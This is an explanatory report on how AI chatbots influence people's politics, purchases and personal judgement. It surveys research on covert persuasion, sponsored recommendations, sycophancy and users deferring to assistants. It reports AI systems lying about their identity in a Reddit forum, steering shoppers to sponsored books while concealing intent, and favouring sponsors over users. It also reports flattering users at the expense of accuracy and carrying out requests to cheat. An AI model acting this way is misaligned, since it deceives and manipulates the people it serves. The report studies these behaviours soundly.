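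A test on Reddit, however, suggests that AI can be persuasive outside the laboratory. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes how researchers in Zurich had GPT-4o post covertly in r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The model's accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. They also lied freely, posing in one case as a rape victim and in another as a trauma counsellor. Nobody paid these readers to consider the arguments, but they had asked for counterarguments by posting in the forum, so the model easily got their attention. Linch still thinks AI is less persuasive in the world than in the laboratory.

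The eight-week experiment has limits too. It covered one policy, chosen because opinions on it should move easily, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more polarised issues. Those issues may also come up less often, as economic problems appeared in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. The weekly payments probably created more chances to persuade than ordinary use would. But participants knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive content, which could have put them on guard. A determined company could also train a model to persuade, or slant its answers on many subjects at once, although that would give outside auditors more to find.

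The experiment lasted eight weeks, but someone may use the same assistant for years. There was no sign that the effect builds up, since the weekly estimates did not rise and people whose earlier conversations offered more openings were no more persuaded. However, the third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged only 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 for the third with the fewest. Because the groups differed by only about one short conversation, comparing them reveals little about the effect of a hundred.

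Even a tiny effect could matter if it reached enough people. In a referendum where 4 million people vote and half of them use the same chatbot, a shift of 1 percentage point among those users would change 20,000 votes from no to yes, enough to overturn a majority of just under 40,000. The experiment's uncertainty interval runs from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 in the intended one, so it doesn't establish even a 1-point shift. The results do suggest that a large covert effect from a restrained instruction like this one is unlikely.

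### Campaign texts that answer back

Some midterm campaigns used AI to hold text conversations with voters. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that imitate a candidate, talk with thousands of people at once and record what each voter wants. Campaigns give the bots approved material, and some use them to try to change voters' minds, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used them despite being "personally pretty against AI".

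The available figures measure how many voters reply, not how many change their votes. Tadepalli, citing CBS News, writes that one campaign heard back from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. If a campaign with that reply rate texted 100,000 people, about 1,700 would reply. If their views shifted by 21 percentage points, as the overt group's did on basic income, the campaign would gain about 357 votes.

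The true number is probably lower, since many replies are brief and some come from existing supporters. Campaign texts that don't use AI may do nearly as well by getting people to the polls. In an experiment with about 7.1 million people during the 2018 midterms, text messages raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or 250 extra voters per 100,000 people (Northeastern Global News, 2026).

### Asking a chatbot how to vote

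Voters who ask a chatbot for advice have already given it their attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *'Who should I vote for?'* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, describes Mia Taylor, a Democrat in Los Angeles, who photographed her ballot and asked Claude how to fill it in. Claude declined at first, but when she asked for progressive voter guides and strategic options, it recommended Karen Bass for mayor as the best way to stop a Republican candidate. Robert Siebelink, who had 61 candidates for governor of California to choose from, finished his whole ballot with Claude's help in under half an hour.

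Requests for voting advice are a very small share of what people ask. In a week of September 2026, Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations with Claude. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 0.51% of US conversations were about elections or voting. In about 0.01%, users asked whom or what to vote for, which implies roughly 25 conversations in the sample. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* similarly found that only 3% of political conversations in April and May ended in advice or a recommendation.

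People ask chatbots about voting more often as an election approaches. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that by Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, ten times the share in September. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote when the question was about a judicial race or ballot measure.

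Many voters start with little information in those contests, and in the survey experiments chatbots moved opinion on an obscure ballot measure far more than support for well-known presidential candidates. A reader commenting on the Free Systems analysis added that people presumably ask about things they are unsure of, so the answers may affect them more than information they never sought. Both points suggest that chatbots have the most influence on low-profile votes, but neither is a measurement of that influence in everyday use. We also can't tell from Taylor's and Siebelink's accounts how they would have voted without Claude.

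This influence need not be harmful. Astral Codex Ten's *Use AI This Election* gives an example prompt in which a voter describes his politics, then asks for advice and for each candidate's policies and endorsements. The chatbot then has to match candidates to his values, which it may do better than he would by guessing. Yamil Velez, one of the researchers behind the eight-week experiment, told the New York Times that it is important to consider the alternative, since most voters are unlikely to spend hours researching their options.

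The match can still be wrong. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots gave incorrect voting information and recommended candidates. Velez also warned that the tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their positions are easier to find. Campaign strategists have noticed this and begun publishing more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points, so a campaign may influence a chatbot's advice without sending the voter a message.

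## Can a chatbot steer purchases without the buyer noticing?

A chatbot can steer purchases without most buyers noticing, at least when the purchase is a cheap book. In an experiment with American e-book readers, 61% chose a secretly sponsored title after talking to a chatbot instructed to promote it, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Only 22% of those shoppers noticed any bias. The experiment shows what a company could do with a chatbot, which may be very different from what today's ads do. OpenAI says that the ads in ChatGPT do not affect its answers.

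A chatbot also has an opportunity to influence shoppers that it rarely has in politics, because someone who asks which book to buy already wants a recommendation.

### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 2,012 people who regularly read e-books. Participants browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles, priced between $3 and $10, and picked one to receive afterwards. The software secretly marked one in five of the displayed books, chosen at random, as sponsored. Because sponsorship was unrelated to quality, about 20% of participants should pick a sponsored book if the promotion has no effect.

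The experiment had five conditions. In search placement, people used an ordinary search page with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. In chat placement, they told a chatbot what they liked and it showed them five books at a time, with the sponsored one first and neutral descriptions of all five. Active persuasion used the same layout, but the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. Labelled persuasion added a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and a "Sponsored" label beside each of them. Concealed persuasion had no label, and the instructions also told the chatbot to hide its intent.

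Everyone in the four chat conditions talked to one of five randomly assigned models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and two Chinese models, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek v3.2.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Difference from chance, in points | Noticed any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.4 | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 6.8 | 10.7% | 3.6% |
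| Active persuasion | 61.2% | 41.2 | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.5 | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 20.7 | 14.6% | 9.5% |

The result for search placement is too close to 20% to distinguish from chance. Chat placement beat chance, but not clearly by more than search did, so replacing a search page with a conversation made little difference on its own. Telling the chatbot to sell made a large difference. If promotion had no effect, about 80 out of 100 shoppers would have picked an unsponsored book. Active persuasion moved about 41 of those 80, just over half, to a sponsored one.

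When the five models actively tried to persuade participants, the share choosing a sponsored book ranged from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5. Each model had only about 80 participants per condition, so the differences between models could be due to chance.

### How many people noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes were asked which books they thought the system favoured. The detection score is the proportion of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who said no scores zero. A person who names two books, one of them sponsored, scores 50%.

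The score therefore depends on both noticing that something is going on and identifying the right books. Under active persuasion, only 22.3% of people noticed something, but those who did identified the books with an average accuracy of 80.1%. Multiplying the two gives the score of 17.9%.

Concealed persuasion by a chatbot raised the share of shoppers choosing a sponsored book from 26.8% to 40.7% but hardly made them more suspicious. About 11% reported bias when the chatbot described every book neutrally and 14.6% when it concealed its persuasion, a difference that could be due to chance.

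The survey question may miss some people who knew about the steering. In the labelled condition, everyone had read a warning and seen the labels, yet only 39.9% reported any bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw which books had sponsors without connecting this to what the chatbot told them. Some may also have felt that open sponsorship doesn't count as bias.

People can know that a chatbot influenced them without knowing that someone paid for that influence. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes a study of undisclosed advertising in chatbot replies, in which many participants said the AI had affected their decisions.

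### The book or a dollar

Choosing a book in an experiment costs nothing, so the researchers then offered participants $1 instead of the book. They chose $1 after almost everyone in a pilot took $2. Afterwards, they explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and let participants choose again.

| Condition | Kept the book at first | Kept it after learning of the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
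| Search placement | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat placement | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Active persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled persuasion | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Concealed persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% |

The differences in the first column could be chance. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction, because people who had been talked into a book kept it as often as people who had not. But this test is easy to pass, since more than 60% of people in every condition preferred a dollar to their book, even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. The result suggests that persuaded people wanted their books no less than the others did, but it doesn't show whether they would have enjoyed another book more.

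After learning of the sponsorship, 26 of the roughly 152 people in the active persuasion group who had kept their book switched to the dollar, and five people in the group switched the other way. Choices in the search group barely changed. The shift away from the book was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along, so they evidently learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the labels. The explanation also presented the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI, which may have led some people to give up a book they would otherwise have kept.

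### Talking down the alternatives

When the chatbots actively tried to persuade users, they used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often when describing sponsored books than when describing the others. Outright false claims were rare, though 3 points more common for sponsored books.

The chatbots added caveats to unsponsored books or described them in a flat line that read like a genre label. Descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer. The caveats and flat descriptions best predicted that a reader would choose a sponsored book, followed by claims that a book suited the reader's tastes. These are only correlations, because the models chose their own tactics and may have used more of them on people who were easier to persuade.

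If the pattern is causal, it helps explain why labels had so little effect. A label on the sponsored book warns the buyer about the praise for that book, but the other four books have no labels, and lukewarm descriptions of them look like honest opinions. Checking the chatbot's statements for accuracy wouldn't catch this kind of steering either.

Concealment made persuasion weaker largely because the chatbots treated the books more evenly. The gap in length between descriptions of sponsored and unsponsored books fell from 67 words to 29, and flat descriptions of unsponsored books became far less common. Hiding the intent comes close to manipulation, since it deceives buyers about whose interests the advice serves. It also reduced sales in this experiment, where 55.5% of people bought sponsored books when the persuasion was labelled and 40.7% did when it was concealed.

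### What a disclosure has to disclose

Labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, but this difference was not statistically significant. The uncertainty interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. Labels may help somewhat, but they are unlikely to remove even half of the 41-point effect. The comparison is also weaker because the researchers tested active persuasion in January 2026 and labelled persuasion in February, with different recruits.

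A more detailed disclosure reduced a chatbot's influence in a political experiment. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no disclosure, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated. It rose by only 6.3 points among those who saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

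The AI label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of every group knew this, including the group without a label. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required this kind of disclosure. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system, but shoppers can know that without knowing who paid for a recommendation.

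The e-book label gave more information than that, since it identified the sponsored products, but it didn't show shoppers the chatbot's instruction to talk them into buying. Quoting the instruction might have worked better, though nobody has tested this with purchases. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't say which part of their disclosure mattered, and they think people might get used to it. Quoting the instruction also depends on the company reporting it honestly.

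### How far the result reaches

An e-book is a small purchase, and the participants weren't spending their own money. Because of logistical problems, they eventually received the price of their book in cash, but they didn't know this while choosing. They had also agreed not to look up the books elsewhere. Someone buying a $900 laptop is likely to read reviews and compare prices, which would give them more chances to discover that the chatbot had undersold the alternatives. But people know less about laptops than about their own taste in novels, which might make them rely on the chatbot more.

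Random sponsorship probably made the task harder for the chatbots, because a real advertiser would pay to reach people who already want something like its product. The experiment also covered only a single session of about 11 minutes, so it can't show whether regular customers would learn to distrust a chatbot that keeps pushing certain products.

The main limitation is that the researchers told the models to sell. Without that instruction, placing products in a chat led only a few more people to choose them than chance would. How much chatbots steer purchases in ordinary use depends on what companies let advertisers buy.

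### What advertisers can buy in late 2026

ChatGPT began showing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, and by August they had reached countries including the United Kingdom, Brazil and Japan, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Adults on the free plan and the cheap Go plan may see ads, while the more expensive plans have none. Free users can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages and features.

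ChatGPT shows labelled ads below its answers. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the advertising system considers the current conversation and, if personalisation is on, past chats and memory. It then ranks eligible ads by factors that include relevance and advertisers' bids. According to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026), a custom language model interprets the conversation and runs the auctions.

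A standard way to combine bids with relevance is a weighted second-price auction, which multiplies each bid by a relevance score, though ChatGPT's exact formula may differ. Suppose a bookshop bids $3 per click with a relevance of 0.9, and a games shop bids $4 with a relevance of 0.5. The bookshop wins by 2.7 to 2.0 and pays only what it needs to stay ahead, which is 2.0 ÷ 0.9, or about $2.22 per click.

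OpenAI says advertisers can't shape, rank or alter ChatGPT's answers. It says the ads run on separate systems and the chat model has no access to them by default. If so, ChatGPT's ads are closer to the two placement conditions than to active persuasion, and they are easier to tell apart from the advice than the ads in either placement condition.

This is the company's own account, and outsiders would need access to its systems to confirm it. In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. That suggests users don't mind the ads, but it is weak evidence that the answers are independent, because people in the e-book experiment rated their experience with the persuading chatbot as highly as with the neutral one, at about 4.2 out of 5.

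Emma Lurie and colleagues conducted an outside audit of who sees ChatGPT's ads. They created 91 simulated accounts and held more than 127,000 conversations. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that they collected 3,602 ads, or roughly one for every 35 conversations. Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to get ads. The odds of seeing an ad fell by 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income, which would compound to a fall of about 64% over a difference of $50,000.

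OpenAI is also testing a format much closer to the persuasion experiment. In September, it announced Sponsored Agents in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks on an ad can chat with an agent that the business sponsors. The user has chosen to talk to the advertiser and so knows about the sponsorship, but shoppers in the experiment's labelled condition knew about it too, and more than half still chose a sponsored book.

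Google's AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine, shows labelled sponsored listings alongside its answers. In October, Google announced that it was extending these listings to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions, according to Sood (2026) in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*. In January, Google had no current plans for ads in the app for Gemini, its separate assistant, according to Fortune (2026). By December, it was preparing to introduce them and planned to use conversations to identify when people might want to buy something, according to Adegbola (2026) in *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app*.

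### When the model knows about the sponsor

Separating ads from answers matters because models tend to favor a sponsor when they know about one. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models in situations where the company's interests conflicted with the user's, and most models favored the company in many of these situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative 83% of the time. GPT-5.1 interrupted a purchase with sponsored options 94% of the time. No real shoppers took part, so these figures measure how often the models promoted sponsored products, but not how many people would buy them.

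Users may have a simple defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated part of this work with twelve models and found that a short request for a table defeats the sponsored recommendations. That would make sense if much of the steering comes from neglecting the alternatives, because a table gives every product the same columns. Most of the e-book shoppers never suspected they were being steered, so users would have to ask for a table routinely, not just when they were suspicious.

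Labelling an ad doesn't fully protect models from its influence either. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled drug ad raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. ChatGPT doesn't show ads near conversations about personal health, and its chat model normally can't see any ad. But a user can press "Ask ChatGPT" for a second opinion on an ad, which shows the ad to the model. The model then sees material written by the advertiser, though OpenAI says that advertisers don't influence what ChatGPT says about the ad.

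## What happens when people let an assistant judge for them?

People usually follow an assistant's judgement when they ask for it, and unless someone tells them the right answers, they may follow a bad assistant as readily as a good one. They also tend to rate assistants higher when the assistants agree with them. This kind of influence doesn't require a campaign or sponsor, because users start the conversation themselves with questions like "am I wrong?" or "what should I text him?"

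In a British trial with 2,302 participants, some had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that 75% of them later said they had followed its advice. The figure was 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. Following the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being compared with a casual chat. The 75% is self-reported and may include people who were already going to do what GPT-4o advised.

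### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025 for signs that Claude was displacing users' own judgement. They looked for ways it could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements and actions. Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might distort her beliefs by giving her a false idea of how well she would suit other work. It might distort her value judgements by leading her to weigh pay and titles above the creative work she really cares about. It might distort her actions if she sends a cover letter it drafted, which leaves out her real reasons for applying.

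To protect privacy, the researchers used AI models to read the chats. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. Distortion of beliefs was mild in chats where Claude failed to correct a wrong statistic, and severe in chats where it confirmed a delusion about a government plot. Distortion of value judgements was severe when the user systematically handed moral questions to Claude, and distortion of actions was severe when the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life.

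| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, the most common use.

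These rates measure the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues couldn't see what users valued or what they did after closing the app, so they rated whether a conversation was the kind that could distort someone's judgement. They compare this potential to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. Whether that control harms the patient depends on how the doctor behaves.

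The researchers also looked for evidence of actual harm in the conversations, such as users expressing regret or having acted on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations (about 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (about 270). They found no distorted value judgements, but those would be hard to detect because someone whose values have shifted may not notice.

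If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, and its users and answers resembled Claude's, 76,000 of those conversations (0.076%) would have severe potential for distorted beliefs. Signs of actually distorted beliefs would appear in 48,000, and signs of distorted actions in 18,000.

Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, since people who regret taking advice often don't go back and tell the chatbot. The rates of severe cases, however, could be too high, because rare events are easy to overcount. When the researchers compared the model's ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one level, but a one-level error is enough to turn a moderate case into a severe one. If the model rated one in ten moderate cases of belief distortion as severe, those errors would make up about 0.04% of all conversations, more than half of the reported severe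 rate. The severe rates are therefore best treated as rough estimates.

### "It wasn't me"

Much of the regret concerned personal messages. In about 50 cases, users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached to romantic interests, relatives and former partners. Many regretted it immediately, writing "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their own intuition. Some described being rejected or ending up in a worse quarrel.

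In other conversations, some longer than 100 exchanges, Claude wrote complete romantic messages, including the emojis, and told users to wait three or four hours before sending the next one. Users sent the messages with few or no changes and came back for more instructions.

A well-written message can still be the wrong one to send. Someone who receives an apology takes it as evidence of what the sender noticed and feels, and a tactful one written by an assistant can mislead them about both. An agent that sends messages itself would remove even the brief pause when the user copies and pastes the text. But these cases don't show what share of AI-written messages people regret, because nobody counted the ones that went well, such as a message that a man finally wrote to his estranged brother with Claude's help and was glad he sent.

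Claude seldom had to push users, who asked for verdicts and scripts and mostly accepted them. Anthropic describes these users as "voluntarily ceding" their agency while Claude obliged. Anthropic has an interest in describing its product this way, but the detailed results support the description. The most common risk to users' beliefs came from Claude agreeing with something they already suspected, and Claude rarely invented information.

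### How good ratings can produce flattery

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A common training method can produce it unintentionally. People rate an assistant's replies or choose between them. Developers train a preference model to predict these judgments, then train the assistant to produce replies that the model scores highly. If people prefer replies that take their side, the assistant learns to take the user's side.

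Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated interactions and found that those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values. But when users had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it, ratings stayed above average. Someone who still believes a false claim has no reason to complain about it. Training an assistant on these ratings can therefore discourage mistakes that users notice but reinforce those they don't.

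Training on preferences doesn't necessarily make an assistant worse. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over the user's judgement, generated up to 32 replies to each, and had a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies pick the best. The replies it picked took over the user's judgement about as often as replies chosen without it, so the model had little effect on the problem. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. But the share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Nobody knows why, though one possible reason is a change in who leaves ratings.

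### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Sycophancy can make people less willing to apologise. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common sycophancy was in 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they are in the wrong. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

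In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI over eight turns. A random half talked to a version that endorsed what they had done about as often as leading commercial models do, and the rest talked to a version that disapproved. The first group felt about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those given critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given flattering advice.

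Cheng and colleagues compared approving replies with disapproving ones and had no neutral group, so some of the difference may come from the critical AI persuading people to apologise. They had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. It is also unclear who was in the wrong in the live conversations, and some of those 800 people may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined quarrels avoid this problem because the forum had already judged them.

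People rated the flattering version's answers about 9% higher in the live conversations, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair". In one of the imagined quarrels, some readers were told that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who were told it came from an AI thought less of it, but it influenced them just as much.

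The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or their point of view. A friend who knows both people might well bring up that point of view, but an assistant usually has only the user's account.

### Following an adviser that is always wrong

It is hard to tell when someone has followed bad advice about a quarrel, because there is no correct answer to check against. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used questions with known answers. American students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and got about half right, no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5 and could change their answers.

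Depending on the group, the assistant argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth it always argued against the student's answer. Some students found out the correct answer after each conversation and others didn't. In the first two experiments, the fifth conversation was about a question the student was unsure about. In the third, it was about the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the assistant had to argue for a false answer.

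| Final question | Feedback after each conversation | Switched, assistant always right before | Switched, assistant always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who got feedback learned to distrust the bad assistant, though not completely. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no clear difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. The high numbers for unsure students overstate the assistant's influence, because the researchers estimate that about 40% of those students would have switched at random. But nearly half of the confident students who got no feedback gave up a correct answer for one from an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row.

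People's trust was high from the first question and fell only when feedback exposed mistakes, although Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and come to trust a good assistant. In the third experiment, the assistant changed 42% of final answers when it discussed the question and 17% when it only stated an answer. In a fourth experiment, students followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. Flattering the student was the tactic most closely correlated with success, though it may not have been the cause.

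Outside a laboratory, people often get feedback late or never. The woman with the savings account will find out within months whether her 4% was an introductory rate, but someone who leaves a partner on an assistant's advice can't find out what would have happened if they had stayed.

However, people sometimes reject an assistant's advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few participants adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. Rejecting poorly justified advice offers limited protection, since a fluent model can give good-sounding reasons for a wrong answer.

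Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the uncritical acceptance of AI answers "cognitive surrender". In three experiments, 1,372 people solved reasoning puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. They could consult an assistant that the researchers had set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Access to it raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered accuracy by about 15 when it was wrong, according to *The AI Mind Trick*. Participants accepted its faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. PsyPost reports that access to the assistant made people more confident even when its advice was wrong. People who enjoy thinking hard about problems were better at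 resisting its wrong answers than those who don't, while greater trust in AI made resistance less likely.

### Cheating without giving the order

Besides wanting a good answer, people may hand over a judgement because they would rather not make it themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* that this can make people less honest.

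The experiments used a standard test of cheating. A participant privately rolls a die ten times, reports each result and earns the reported number in cents. Honest reporting earns about 35 cents on average, and reporting ten sixes earns 60. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or left the reporting to a machine, which they instructed in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each of the six possible rolls. Others chose one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from, ranging from fully honest to all sixes. The rest set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

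| How participants reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for the machine | About 75% |
| Chose examples for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| Set the dial | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same results. The dial's seven positions may exaggerate the last figure, because they make it easy to choose a setting just short of full honesty. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead.

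The likely explanation is that people want the money but don't want to think of themselves as cheats. Anyone who writes the rule "if the roll is 1, report 6" is explicitly telling the machine to lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit only sets a goal, and still gets the extra cents when the machine lies to reach it. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

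The results don't prove this explanation. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral feelings and found no clear pattern. Honesty also fell by 20 points among people who had to write the rules. The researchers hadn't expected that drop, and vagueness can't explain it.

The problem was smaller when people gave instructions in ordinary language, as they do with assistants. When 390 people wrote instructions for the die task, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, similar to the share with explicit rules. People also didn't clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. The bigger difference was in how often agents obeyed. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though obeying paid them more, while four AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 95%. In a second task,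 declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, the models carried out about 60%.

Those models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. Explicitly forbidding false reports worked best as a safeguard, especially when the researchers added the ban to the end of the user's own instructions. General reminders about fairness and integrity helped less. But someone has to foresee the particular form of cheating to ban it, which is hard when the same assistant might fill in a tax return one minute and an insurance claim the next.

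### When deferring makes sense

Much of this reliance is reasonable, as when people rely on a pharmacist for doses or a satnav for directions. Sharma and colleagues say that deference isn't harmful in itself, and that losing a skill needn't disempower anyone, as when a sailor who has GPS forgets how to navigate by the stars. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines appropriate reliance as following an AI's advice when it is good and relying on oneself when it isn't, so ignoring good advice is also a mistake.

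The puzzle experiments can even support deferring to an assistant. If a correct assistant adds 25 points of accuracy and a wrong one takes away 15, access to it raises average accuracy as long as it is right more than 37.5% of the time, because 0.375 × 25 equals 0.625 × 15. Good assistants are right far more often than that on many kinds of question. *When AI Gives Advice* offers some favourable evidence on personal matters too, describing two studies in which experts ranked AI advice above the top-voted advice on Reddit. But average accuracy counts all mistakes equally, and one wrong answer about a drug dose can matter more than a hundred right ones about films.

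Relying on an adviser serves a user's own values when the adviser knows more than she does about how to get what she wants, and she still decides what that is. The savings account is a good case for deference because the woman wants her money to be safe and to earn more, and an assistant can compare fifty banks faster than she can. She loses nothing by skipping the comparison if the result is accurate and no sponsor has influenced it. If she is instead deciding whether to forgive her sister, an assistant can usefully point out how the quarrel might look from the other side, but it can't know better than she does how much the friendship is worth to her.

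Many questions involve both facts and personal preferences. Choosing an investment depends on facts about returns and on how much worry the investor can stand, so an assistant that picks one has judged both for her. In the die task, choosing the goal "maximize profit" also meant deciding whether to lie, though it might look like a harmless business goal.

She also needs a reason to believe that the adviser is better informed. The experiments with students suggest that she won't get one from the conversation alone, since a wrong assistant can sound as convincing as a right one. She can check the rate on the bank's own page, or ask someone who knows her sister.

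## When does influence become manipulation, and what would consent require?

On most accounts, influence becomes manipulation when it changes what someone believes or does by means other than giving good reasons. Philosophers disagree about which means count, and therefore about whether common chatbot behaviour such as flattery is manipulative. People can consent in advance to influence they won't notice, but clicking "I agree" on terms of service rarely counts as such consent. EU law bans manipulation by AI systems only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, which leaves out most everyday steering.

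### Four accounts and their hard cases

The simplest account equates manipulation with deception, but people also commonly call nagging manipulative, and a teenager who nags for a new phone deceives nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes the political theorist Robert Goodin, who proposed two tests in 1980: whether the influence is deceptive, and whether it goes against the person's presumed will. A chatbot that invents evidence for a conspiracy theory will usually meet both.

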